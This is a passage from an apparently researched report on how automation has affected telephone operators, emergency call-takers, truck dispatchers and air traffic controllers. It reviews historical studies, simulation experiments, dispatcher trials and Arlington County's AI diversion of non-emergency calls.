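Women who came of working age after a cutover were nonetheless about as likely to have a job as before. The share employed changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. But the margin of error on the first figure runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so it does not rule out the possibility that none of the lost operator jobs were replaced. The figures by occupation are more convincing. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in waitressing rose by 0.8 points and the share in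 typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5. After a cutover, these women entered occupations whose typical pay was on average about 1% lower, and about 2% lower for those aged 20 or under.

Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that other jobs grew because employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked at switchboards. Help-wanted advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20% after cutovers, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed such workers before. Cheaper telephone calls, the natural explanation on Bessen's account of cotton, don't fit the evidence. Newspapers reported that telephone rates usually went up at a cutover, and an earlier version of the paper (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) calculated that dialling saved only 2.4 seconds a call, or less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone.

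That conclusion rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and office work was expanding nationwide at the time. It also did not hold in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where young women's employment fell after a cutover. Results were worse in manufacturing cities too, where most industrial jobs went to men.

Women who were already operators did worse than those who came after them. Most women changed their names at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that descendants had put on a genealogy website to follow the operators from one census to the next. They traced about 27,000 operators this way, roughly one in six, and weighted the sample to make it representative. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood.

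Ten years later, operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not, a drop of about a third. Women over 25, who had the most invested in the job, were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. These figures compare the typical pay of occupations, because the census did not ask about individual income until 1940. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back at the telephone company a year after the change, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 had neither.

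Operators were still needed for long-distance calls, information and emergency services, and for subscribers who did not yet have a dial. The remaining work was more complex, so it went to experienced women, and the workforce aged quickly.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators at other employers' switchboards | Young white American-born women, as a share of telephone-industry operators |
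|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

The telephone industry employed more operators in 1940, when 60% of Bell telephones had dials, than in 1920. The dial therefore did not eliminate operators nationally in this period, although it came close to eliminating the job for young women looking for their first job in cities with dial service. In 1930, when a third of Bell telephones already had dials, the occupation still looked strong by national headcount.

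### Enhanced 911 in Pennsylvania

In the 1990s, Enhanced 911 automated a much smaller part of the emergency call-taker's job, which was finding out where the caller was. It matches the caller's telephone number to a database of addresses and shows the location on the call-taker's screen almost at once. Without it, the call-taker has to get the address from the caller, who may be panicking, a child, or visiting a friend whose address they don't know. Some Pennsylvania counties had only Basic 911, which gave callers the short number but no automatic location. Others had no 911 service, so callers first had to find a seven-digit number.

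Athey and Stern (2000), in *The Adoption and Impact of Advanced Emergency Response Services*, examined ambulance records for cardiac emergencies in 1995. Ambulances arrived 5% faster in counties with Enhanced 911 than in counties with basic 911 or none, and got patients from the scene to hospital about 10% faster. They found no direct link between a county's system and its death rate. Other differences between the counties might also have affected the comparison, since adoption varied with population and politics. Conservative-voting counties were less likely to have an advanced system.

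Athey and Stern's later study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Emergency Health Care Outcomes* (2002), is stronger because it follows counties over time. It uses data from 1994 to 1996, when almost half of Pennsylvania's 67 counties changed their technology. They built an index of cardiac patients' condition when the ambulance arrived, which a faster response should improve, and also looked at deaths in the first hours and at hospital charges. Enhanced 911 raised short-term survival by about 1%, from 96.2%. Because only 3.8% of patients had been dying in that period, this prevented about a quarter of early deaths. They also found evidence that hospital charges fell.

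A county that replaces its call system might improve its ambulances or training in the same year, and the effects of those improvements would then be attributed to the new technology. Athey and Stern checked a likely source of this error, a change in job design called Emergency Medical Dispatching, in which call-takers ask medical questions, give instructions over the telephone and decide which calls get an ambulance first. Controlling for it did not change the results for Enhanced 911.

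The same check bears on the O-ring model, which implies that a call-taker who no longer has to get an address out of the caller should get more out of medical questioning. The two changes together should then have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Athey and Stern found no significant interaction, positive or negative, though with only 67 counties and three years of data they could easily have missed a modest one. The result is still some evidence against assuming that time freed in one part of a call automatically improves the rest.

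Athey and Stern measured productivity by patient outcomes, so their results do not show how many call-takers the counties employed. Their earlier study describes how the technology could change staffing. Adopting 911 usually meant more centralised call-taking, with dedicated staff replacing people who had answered the telephone alongside other duties. Call-takers covering a larger area knew its roads less well, but Enhanced 911 reduced this problem by supplying the caller's location. This made it easier to merge centres, and merged centres need fewer people to handle the same calls. It also made local knowledge less important, which could open the job to more applicants and, on Autor and Thompson's theory, hold down its pay. It is unclear whether either effect occurred in Pennsylvania.

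### Computers in trucks

In the early 1990s, truck dispatchers often didn't know where their trucks were. Radios reached only about 25 miles, and drivers beyond that range stopped every three or four hours to call in. Dispatchers planned the day's loads in the morning and revised the plan as delays and new orders came up, but they couldn't tell a distant driver about a change until the next call. Trucks drove home empty past freight they could have carried. Mobile phones helped during the decade, although coverage was patchy.

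Two kinds of on-board computer came into use around this time. Trip recorders logged speed, braking and stops, and managers read the log after the truck returned. More advanced systems also reported the truck's position, often by satellite, and carried messages between driver and dispatcher. Hubbard's *Information, Decisions, and Productivity* compares trucks with and without these devices, using US Census Bureau surveys of about 36,000 tractor-trailer trucks in 1992 and 22,000 in 1997. The share with the advanced system rose from 11% to 25% between the two surveys.

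The obvious comparison is misleading, because firms may put computers in the trucks they use most. Hubbard therefore split the yearly total into two parts:

Loaded miles = loaded miles per shift × shifts in use

Better dispatching should raise the first part. But the surveys recorded only in how many weeks a truck carried anything, and a truck could work one shift or ten in a week. Hubbard estimated shifts by assuming that an old truck covers as many miles per shift as a new one. In his worked example, new trucks are in use for 10% more weeks than old ones and cover 20% more loaded miles. Under that assumption, the extra miles come only from extra shifts, so 10% more weeks means 20% more shifts. If trucks with computers are also in use for 10% more weeks but cover 25% more loaded miles, the remaining 5% is the gain per shift.

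In the 1997 data, trucks with the advanced system covered 12.7% more loaded miles per shift than trucks with no computer. The gain is about 8,200 miles a year per truck, or five fewer empty or idle hours in a 40-hour week. Trip recorders alone made no detectable difference. Both devices let managers check up on drivers, but only the advanced system helped dispatchers reassign trucks during the day, so Hubbard attributes most of the gain to better dispatching.

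In 1992 the advanced systems had shown no such effect. The trade press at the time described firms using them as a substitute for the telephone, and Hubbard suggests that dispatchers needed time, and better software such as maps, to use the new information. The gains were also uneven. Long-distance trucks with ordinary box trailers and the advanced system made up about 15% of the national fleet but accounted for 73% of the benefit. Across the industry the increase was 3.3%, and Hubbard thinks the average truck would have gained almost nothing from a computer. Finding a load for the return trip matters most when a truck is far from home and its schedule is irregular.

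The surveys did not identify the trucks' owners, so well-run firms might have bought more computers and also been better at filling trucks without them. Hubbard replies that such firms should then have been ahead in 1992 as well, and they weren't. This is a good answer, but he acknowledges that it doesn't cover firms that adopted the computers between the two surveys.

According to Hubbard, dispatchers' jobs changed little and didn't require much training. He told Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution* that "information empowers dispatchers to make better decisions." The computers therefore augmented dispatchers' work, but they may have substituted for some drivers. If the amount of freight is fixed, 12.7% more loaded miles per truck means that the same work takes 11% fewer trucks and roughly 11% fewer drivers. Freight was growing, and the number of drivers rose by 27% between 1992 and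 1997, but it might have risen more without the computers.

A survey of trucks also can't show how many trucks each dispatcher handled. Fewer drivers calling in would have reduced dispatchers' workload. But dispatchers who can reach every driver at any moment have many more chances to rearrange the day's schedule, and managers may expect them to do so.

### Why operators lost their jobs and dispatchers did not

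The simplest explanation is that AT&T eliminated the local operator's job by automating nearly all of it, while the other two technologies automated one input and so improved the service. Other differences between the cases could also explain the different outcomes.

Differences in demand growth explain the outcomes poorly. AT&T automated because its network was growing so fast, whereas a better emergency call system does not increase the number of heart attacks. If growing demand were enough to protect workers, operators should have been the safest of the three groups. They weren't, because the growth needed to keep everyone busy was enormous. By the break-even formula, a machine that removes 80% of the staff time per call requires five times as many calls, far more than a system that saves only a small part of each call. The simple reading holds up well on this point.

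Ownership is harder to rule out as an explanation. AT&T was a private company with little competition in most cities, and it had a direct financial interest in employing fewer operators. It was also nearly the only employer that needed their skills, which helps explain why displaced operators moved to lower-paid work. County governments make no profit from a smaller call centre, though they do have budgets to balance. Trucking offers a partial test, since some fleets belong to the companies whose goods they carry and others work for hire. Hubbard found similar gains in both. However, Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that the features that improved dispatching shifted hauls towards for-hire carriers. Some dispatchers at manufacturers and retailers may therefore have lost work to better-equipped dispatchers elsewhere, and this would not show up in an average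 across all trucks.

Athey and Stern's study and Hubbard's both cover the mid-1990s, when the US economy was expanding. The telephone results from the Depression suggest that the same technology harms workers more when other employers aren't hiring, an effect neither 1990s study could have detected.

A more basic problem is that the researchers measured different things. Feigenbaum and Gross counted workers, Athey and Stern measured patients' health, and Hubbard measured miles. Someone who studied dial telephones the way Hubbard studied trucks would have reported a service improvement of 2.4 seconds a call and might have missed what happened to the operators. A count of Pennsylvania's call-takers might have found job losses where counties merged their centres. It is sensible to infer that call-takers and dispatchers kept their jobs, because the technology took over only a small part of their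 work, but none of these researchers tested this by counting them.

A useful measure of AI's effect on a dispatch job is therefore the share of the person's day that the software takes over, which depends on how the employer has divided up the work. Satellite tracking relieved the dispatchers Hubbard studied of check calls, but they still had plenty of other work. The same automation would remove most of the job of someone who makes check calls all day.

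The telephone case also suggests that automation would affect beginners first. AT&T's machines removed the work that beginners did and left the work that experienced women did, and an AI system that takes the simple calls at an emergency centre would do much the same. Because turnover was so high, most of the lost jobs were ones that young women would otherwise have been hired to do. In trucking, a researcher who stopped in 1992 would have concluded that on-board computers did not improve dispatching, and someone who studies an AI system early on could make the same mistake.

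How much warning workers will get is less certain. In the earlier version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross expected most modern automation to arrive more gradually than a cutover. But AT&T needed two or three years to prepare each exchange, because it had to win regulators' approval, install the machines and give every subscriber a new telephone and directory. A city that puts an AI agent on its non-emergency line has to do very little of this, and callers can keep their telephones.

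It is hard to predict from this history where automation will stop. Mechanical switches could only connect calls, so people kept doing long-distance and information work for years. A language model that books pickups today may be able to handle complaints after an update, which would leave even less work for people. Women who could no longer become operators found jobs as typists and secretaries, but language models can do much of that work too. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone switching directly affected a small share of total employment compared with AI. Local economies coped with losing one kind of entry-level job at a time, which is weak evidence that they could cope with losing several similar kinds at once.

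These records also contain almost no information about the burden on each worker. The census recorded that operators in 1940 were older and more often married than those in 1920, but not how many calls they handled in an hour or whether a shift of long-distance and emergency calls tired them faster than a shift of local ones.

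## Controlled experiments on operators who work with automation

Experimenters can measure the burden on each worker directly. They give the same people the same work with and without automation, or choose at random who gets the automation. A difference in the results is then most likely due to the automation rather than to differences between the people or the days.

### What the experiments measure

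The usual measure of workload is NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire developed by NASA's Human Performance Group. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. In one common version, each rating runs from 0 to 100 and the score is the average of the six. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) used this version with pilots.

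Very different ratings can produce the same average. Suppose a call-taker on a busy evening gives ratings of 80, 10, 80, 30, 70 and 30, in the order above. A colleague who struggles to stay alert while watching an automated system all night gives 60, 10, 10, 30, 90 and 100. Both average 50. Some researchers use only part of the scale. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people who searched for casualties by drone, with and without an AI assistant, rated only mental demand, effort and frustration.

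Air traffic researchers often ask during the task instead. In the simulation that Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, analysed, a chime every three minutes prompted controllers to rate their workload from 1 to 6. Anyone who didn't answer within 20 seconds got a 6, on the assumption that they were too busy. (A controller who had dozed off would have got a 6 too.)

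Experimenters also measure how quickly people spot a problem and how quickly they fix it. To test whether people notice failures, they make the automation break down or give wrong advice without warning. "Situation awareness" means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Researchers test it with questions about the traffic or infer it from people's mistakes. Asking people how aware they feel is less reliable. In a 1999 simulation by Willems and Truitt, which Claudatos summarises, controllers who only watched the traffic remembered less about it than controllers who directed it, but they rated their own awareness no lower.

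### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument about what automation does to operators. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators with the rest, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, and that skill fades without use. A practised plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while one who is out of practice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Knowledge that operators seldom use also gets harder to recall. Someone who has only been watching lacks an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Operators of automated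 plants usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to perform better than usual even though they are likely to perform worse.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

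Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. But that review used case studies, and cases that illustrate such a plausible argument are easy to find. A better test is to derive predictions from the argument. While automation works, people should get better results with less effort. When it fails, they should do worse than people who had been doing the task themselves all along, and the gap should grow with the amount of automation.

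The argument also fits some dispatch jobs better than others. A call-taker whose centre diverts calls about towed cars to an AI spends more of the shift on emergencies, not on watching the AI, and so gets more practice at the hard part of the job. Bainbridge makes the same exception for plants where frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Air traffic controllers and people who supervise driverless vehicles are much closer to the operators Bainbridge had in mind.

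### When the automation breaks down

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a task or did a later stage of it. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose consistently with the degree of automation, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means there was no pattern.

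| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload rating | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The performance results fit Bainbridge's argument, but the workload results are mixed. Workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four, so an employer can't assume that a tool which does more of the work will make the job feel lighter.

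The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared software that only supplies or analyses information with software that also chooses the action. The correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Choosing the action themselves seems to keep people aware of the situation. If so, Enhanced 911, which shows the caller's location on the screen, is fairly safe because the call-taker still decides what to do, while software that picks the ambulance is riskier.

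These correlations show how consistent an effect is, but not how large. A breakdown that delays people by two seconds every time would score the same as one that delays them by two minutes. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another automation researcher, argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can use experiments like these to predict how people will perform in a real control room. That may be too pessimistic, since the three experiments with experts in realistic simulations had similar results to the others, although three is not many.

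### Controllers without their routine tasks

Air traffic simulations test more directly what happens when software takes over the predictable tasks in a skilled job. Claudatos used data from a NASA simulation in which eight retired controllers, with an average of 25 years' experience, each worked a high-altitude sector near Cleveland. Their main task was to mark conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. In some runs they also accepted each arriving aircraft from the neighbouring controller, talked to the pilot, and handed the aircraft on when it left the sector. In other runs software did these additional tasks. Traffic was either at current levels or 20% higher.

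With 20% more traffic, the controllers reported a heavier workload, and without the software they became significantly worse at detecting conflicts. With the software, the drop in detection performance was not statistically significant, but with only eight participants, this is weak evidence that there was no drop. The controllers were slowest to detect conflicts when they had the software and the lighter traffic. Claudatos suggests they may have had too little to do.

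An experiment in the same laboratory automated a more central task. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues had eight retired controllers resolve conflicts in two conditions. In one, the controllers watched the traffic and found the conflicts themselves. In the other, the screen hid all aircraft until the software detected a conflict, then showed the whole sector with the two aircraft highlighted. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they found the conflict themselves and 49% when the software found it. With 20% more traffic, the gap was wider, at 64% and 51%.

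Part of this gap may come from the set-up. When the screen came back on, labels sometimes overlapped and controllers had to move them first. Controllers who found a conflict themselves may also have begun thinking about it before pressing the key that started the clock. Mercer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would build a real system that blanks the screen. The screen recordings are more persuasive than the timings. They show that controllers fitted each instruction into a larger plan when they had been watching the traffic, but tended to fix one conflict at a time when the software monitored it for them. Controllers work out much of the solution while they search for the problem, even though a task list would show detecting and resolving conflicts as separate tasks.

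Automation can still add capacity. In a 2008 study that Claudatos describes, Prevot and colleagues tested retired controllers at double and triple the current traffic level. At triple the traffic, the controllers needed software that proposed conflict-free routes to cope. When they had enough time, though, their own routes caused less delay than the software's.

Claudatos also describes a 2015 experiment by Balfe and colleagues in which six railway signallers directed trains with different amounts of help from software, and a disruption occurred halfway through each run. Most of the signallers performed better and reported a lower workload with the most advanced software, though two did better with a simpler tool. Workload also rose most sharply after the disruption when signallers used the most advanced software, which Balfe and colleagues attribute to the effort of catching up on a situation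 they had stopped following.

Someone who supervises several machines has to make that effort every time one of them needs help. It is part of the intervention time in the fan-out formula. More automation doesn't reliably solve the problem. In one of the meta-analysis's 16 experiments on routine performance, Air Force personnel planning routes for drones did worse as the degree of automation rose.

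### Too little to do

People who are idle for long enough get worse at their jobs, but the staffing formulas count idle time as spare capacity. Bainbridge describes a monitoring job without real skill as "very boring but very responsible", and says that at one automated plant managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. In the signalling experiment, operators with the most advanced software spent the most time sitting back and watching, and some stopped watching altogether.

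Experienced workers manage their own load to some extent. In a 2007 simulation by Lee and colleagues, also in Claudatos's review, controllers dropped less essential tasks, such as tidying the labels on the screen, as traffic built up and returned to them when it was quiet. Dispatchers can postpone some record-keeping and rostering in the same way. Automating work that people save for quiet periods therefore gives them little relief when they are busiest and leaves them even less to do when it is quiet.

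It is unclear how common harmful underload is. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partly automated driving found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a level similar to that of manual driving.

Emergency calls come in bunches, so a dispatcher with nothing to do may be needed five minutes later. This weakens the case for responding to underload by cutting staff, even though fewer people would each have more to do.

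### Two trials with working dispatchers

Randomised trials in real emergency centres avoid the doubts about experiments that use students and simulators. In a Copenhagen trial, a machine-learning model listened to emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the likelihood that the patient was in cardiac arrest. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report very different results for the model's accuracy and for how much it helped dispatchers.

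The model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests. It identified 85.0% of these arrests, while dispatchers identified 77.5%. It also gave many more false alarms. Of the calls the model flagged as arrests, 17.8% were arrests, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers flagged.

To test whether the alerts helped, the researchers took calls that the model had flagged as possible cardiac arrests and showed the alert to the dispatcher in a random half of them. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the final comparison, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, and the model had typically flagged the call about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. Dispatchers began CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the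 alert and 61.9% without it, which was also not a significant difference.

The tool's result was disappointing, but the trial had little chance of producing a good one. It included only cardiac arrests that the model had recognized, and dispatchers recognize most of those too. Even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had used to plan the trial's size. The results are compatible with either no benefit or a worthwhile one.

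Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. That isn't surprising, since 2,122 of the 2,581 alerts assigned for display were false and dispatchers had been told to respond by sending an ambulance and a doctor at once. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) offers another possible reason from air traffic control, where people may reject advice from software that solves problems differently from them. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that heeding every alert, including those hidden from dispatchers, would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. The additional arrests caught seem worth the extra ambulances, but dispatchers saw the alerts one at a time, and most were false.

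A Swedish tool had more success. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where an ambulance became free while two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients, and in a random half of cases the screen showed which one the software rated at highest risk. Across 1,245 such decisions, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs recorded later, 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have picked that patient 55.7% of the time.

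The evidence for this improvement is fragile. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues say that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could make it non-significant. They also stopped before reaching the planned 1,500 decisions because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. The change in dispatchers' behaviour is much clearer. They chose the patient with the higher risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the scores and 54.0% when they couldn't. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because dispatchers repeated them before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 had been assigned to the group without scores, which suggests that some dispatchers were trying to get around the random assignment to see the scores.

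The Swedish dispatchers may have taken the advice because they had asked for it and had to make the choice anyway, whereas the Danish alert interrupted dispatchers. The Swedish tool also seems to have saved time. The median delay between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, though the researchers hadn't planned to test this. Dispatchers used the tool only once or twice a day on average, so even if all the time saved were staff time, it would amount to a few minutes a day. In Copenhagen, calls were no shorter with the alert. Both tools are meant to improve decisions, and neither would give an employer much reason to change the number of staff.

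### Language models

Both trials used older kinds of machine learning, and randomised evidence on language models is much harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18, of which only the Danish and Swedish trials were randomised. They excluded preprints and conference papers, where a lot of AI research appears first.

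Two of the 18 used language models, both on invented cases. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time about which of several patients should get an ambulance first, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. In the other, language models played both the dispatcher and the caller, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91% of calls. Lee and colleagues list dispatchers' workload among the outcomes researchers should measure.

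*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models with human controllers in realistic exchanges with pilots. The best set-up scored 0.31 on a scale of word overlap where 1 means identical. Differences in wording can be harmless, but the models often made wrong decisions while sounding like controllers. Showing them a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like a controller but did not improve the scores judges gave their answers. The paper recommends keeping language models out of direct control for now and using them to draft routine transmissions instead.

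Models are improving quickly, so the scores may soon be out of date. But anyone who has to check a model's drafts can't tell from the phrasing whether a decision is bad. A controller can quickly check a routine message, such as one telling a pilot to change radio frequency. Checking an instruction to climb through other traffic means redoing most of the thinking, so the draft saves little time.

### Practice, rotation and automation that varies with load

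As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, she argued that training should teach general problem-solving strategies. The most successful automated systems, which rarely require an operator to intervene, may require the most operator training.

Training could well affect the experimental results too. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by letting them experience an automation failure beforehand, although earlier research had found that this affects how people work with automation. A well-trained workforce might recover better than the students did. But half an hour of practice in an eight-hour shift takes 6% of staff time, which would use up more than half of the saving in a control room whose software cut the work by 10%.

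AI may reduce the staff time needed for practice. Chen and Ma (2026) report in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* that a new call-taker can need up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction, which takes an experienced colleague off live calls. They worked with Nashville's emergency communications department to build a system for practising on simulated calls, and 190 users completed 1,120 sessions in six months. In *LogiDebrief* (2025), 27 people, mostly trainees, compared automated feedback on practice calls with a human reviewer's, without being told which was which. One said the automated feedback came so quickly that they could fit in more calls. Such tools could replace some of the easy calls that trainees used to learn on, but only a comparison on live calls would show whether people trained this way do as well.

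If attention fades after about half an hour of monitoring, staff can rotate between a monitoring post and one where they do the work themselves. This also gives them practice without separate practice time. Rotation requires enough hands-on posts for everyone to have a turn, and each further round of automation reduces the number of these posts.

The most promising response is to vary the level of automation with the operator's workload. Claudatos's results suggest this, since the software helped in heavy traffic and seemed to do harm in light traffic. Bainbridge cites a similar finding that pilots did better by hand on a single simple task and better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In one early design, the computer took over a decision only when other tasks were already waiting for the operator.

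The invented call centre from the staffing calculations could do this at night, when turning the AI off would lengthen the average wait by only 5 seconds and give the two people on duty some easy calls back. In the busy hours, with the eight people who remain after the staff cut, turning it off would raise the average wait from 10 seconds to nearly 40. An employer that has reduced its staff to match the software can therefore vary the automation only when minimum cover gives it more people than it needs.

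People also have to know at every moment which tasks the computer is handling, or neither may do a given task. When people can choose when to use the computer, they may do the opposite of what the designers intend. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 report that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it when loads were heavy.

### Short sessions and fixed staffing

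Skill loss is central to Bainbridge's argument, but it is the part these experiments test least, because skills fade over months or years and a simulator run lasts about an hour. The breakdown experiments show what happens when people lose track of a situation, which takes minutes. An hour is also too short to show fatigue from a run of hard calls or a sixth compulsory overtime shift.

The choice of participants probably makes automation look safer than it is. The retired controllers in the NASA simulations had agreed to take part and had decades of experience working traffic themselves. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. A controller who had worked with automated handoffs and conflict alerts since training might do much worse when those tools failed, or might have learned habits that the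 retired controllers lacked.

The experimenters also decided how much work each person got. Every simulated sector had one controller, whatever the software did, and the Danish and Swedish trials changed what dispatchers saw on their screens but not how many were on duty. In the NASA simulation, the researchers raised traffic by 20% to test a higher level. In a real control centre, a manager could produce the same increase by merging sectors or leaving a post vacant, and go well past 20% if the first increase caused no trouble.

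## Emergency call centres that send routine calls to AI

Managers of several US emergency communications centres now have to decide how many people to keep on duty, because AI has taken over part of the work. They use it to divert calls on their non-emergency lines, which people ring about barking dogs, parked cars and fallen trees. One of these centres serves Arlington County, Virginia, which has about 240,000 residents and includes the Pentagon. Its operations manager, Timothy Kane, has written a fairly detailed account of how the system works and how it affected the number of calls.

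### A towed car in Arlington

Suppose a resident comes out of a restaurant, finds their car gone and rings the county's non-emergency line. As Kane, in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, describes it, the call then goes like this:

1. A recorded greeting tells the caller which line they have reached, instructs them to hang up and dial 911 if they have an emergency, and asks why they are calling.
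2. The software compares the answer with lists of phrases from earlier callers. Each list leads to a "workflow", a short script for one type of request.
3. If the answer matches the towing list, the software asks the caller to confirm that this is what they are calling about. A caller who says no goes to a call-taker.
4. A caller who says yes hears that the system can text them a link to a public web page with records of towed vehicles.
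5. If the caller agrees, the software sends the text, thanks them and ends the call.

The caller can opt out at several points and join the ordinary queue for a call-taker.

To build the phrase lists, the centre moved its whole non-emergency line to Amazon's cloud service in the spring of 2023 and spent about 30 days recording the reasons people gave for calling. The first workflow was first used when a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent storms, led to a surge in calls about fallen trees, power cuts and dead traffic lights. The county already had a web page for reporting these, so the software only had to send callers there. The towing workflow followed in July 2024.

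Recognising what the caller wants is only part of what the call-taker used to do. Somebody still has to put the tow records on the web page, and the text link leaves the caller to search them, just as the telephone dial shifted work onto the customer. Most people with a smartphone probably won't mind, but the link doesn't help someone calling from a landline.

When Kane wrote, the county was about to launch a more capable bot that would talk with callers in their own language and use the county's web pages to answer their questions. The results so far come from the simpler system.

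### How much work left the room

In 2022 the Arlington centre had 53 full-time employees, including administrators. It handled 78,552 emergency calls to 911 and 264,414 administrative calls. (Kane puts non-emergency calls at 70.3% of the total, although these two counts give 77%. Perhaps some people on the ordinary lines had emergencies.)

Many of the routine calls were about fire alarms or towed vehicles. Staff entered 24,097 calls about fire alarms, because Virginia requires owners to notify the fire marshal when an alarm is out of service. They also entered 19,318 notices that a vehicle had been towed or repossessed, not counting later calls from people looking for their cars. By comparison, they entered 839 cardiac arrests in the same year.

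Kane reports that tow and alarm calls took up three hours of each shift. This must be the total for the whole room, because the two types together came to only about 119 calls a day. Three hours would cover the 60 calls in a twelve-hour shift at three minutes each, or the 40 calls in an eight-hour shift at four and a half minutes each. If ten people had each spent three hours on them, the average call would have taken at least half an hour. With two or three shifts a day, the total is six to nine staff hours, which is the work of between one and two employees if a fifth of their paid time goes on leave and training.

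Kane gives three measures of what happened after the centre adopted the software. They are easier to compare as daily rates.

| What Kane counted | Period | Calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative calls received | 2022 | 724 |
| Fall in non-emergency calls | June to December 2023, against the same months of 2022 | 19 |
| Fall in administrative calls | First half of 2024, against the first half of 2022 | 122 |
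| Workflow interactions | May 28, 2024 to February 15, 2025 | 285 |

The fall of 122 calls a day, or 22,167 over six months, is about 17% of the 2022 rate. The AI wasn't responsible for all of it, because the county had also hired an outside vendor to handle tow notices from towing companies. Staff had been entering 53 of these notices a day, so if the vendor took them all, it accounts for more than two fifths of the fall. The towing workflow, which serves the owners of the cars, didn't start until the following month.

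The 2023 figure is also hard to explain. Calls fell by 19 a day, which is less than the number of tow notices alone, so either the vendor had not yet taken over most of those notices or other types of call had increased. Call numbers change from year to year for many reasons, and one bad storm can add thousands. Kane doesn't compare Arlington with a similar county that lacked the software, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened anyway.

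The 285 interactions a day would be 39% of the 2022 call rate, more than twice the fall in the first half of 2024. Part of the gap may be real growth, since the centre kept adding workflows. But an interaction may not resolve the call. A person can enter the towing workflow, hear about the text link and ask for a call-taker. Another can accept the link, fail to find their car and ring again, which could add two interactions and still leave a call for staff. Kane describes the interactions as redirected calls, but the total doesn't show how many callers got what they needed.

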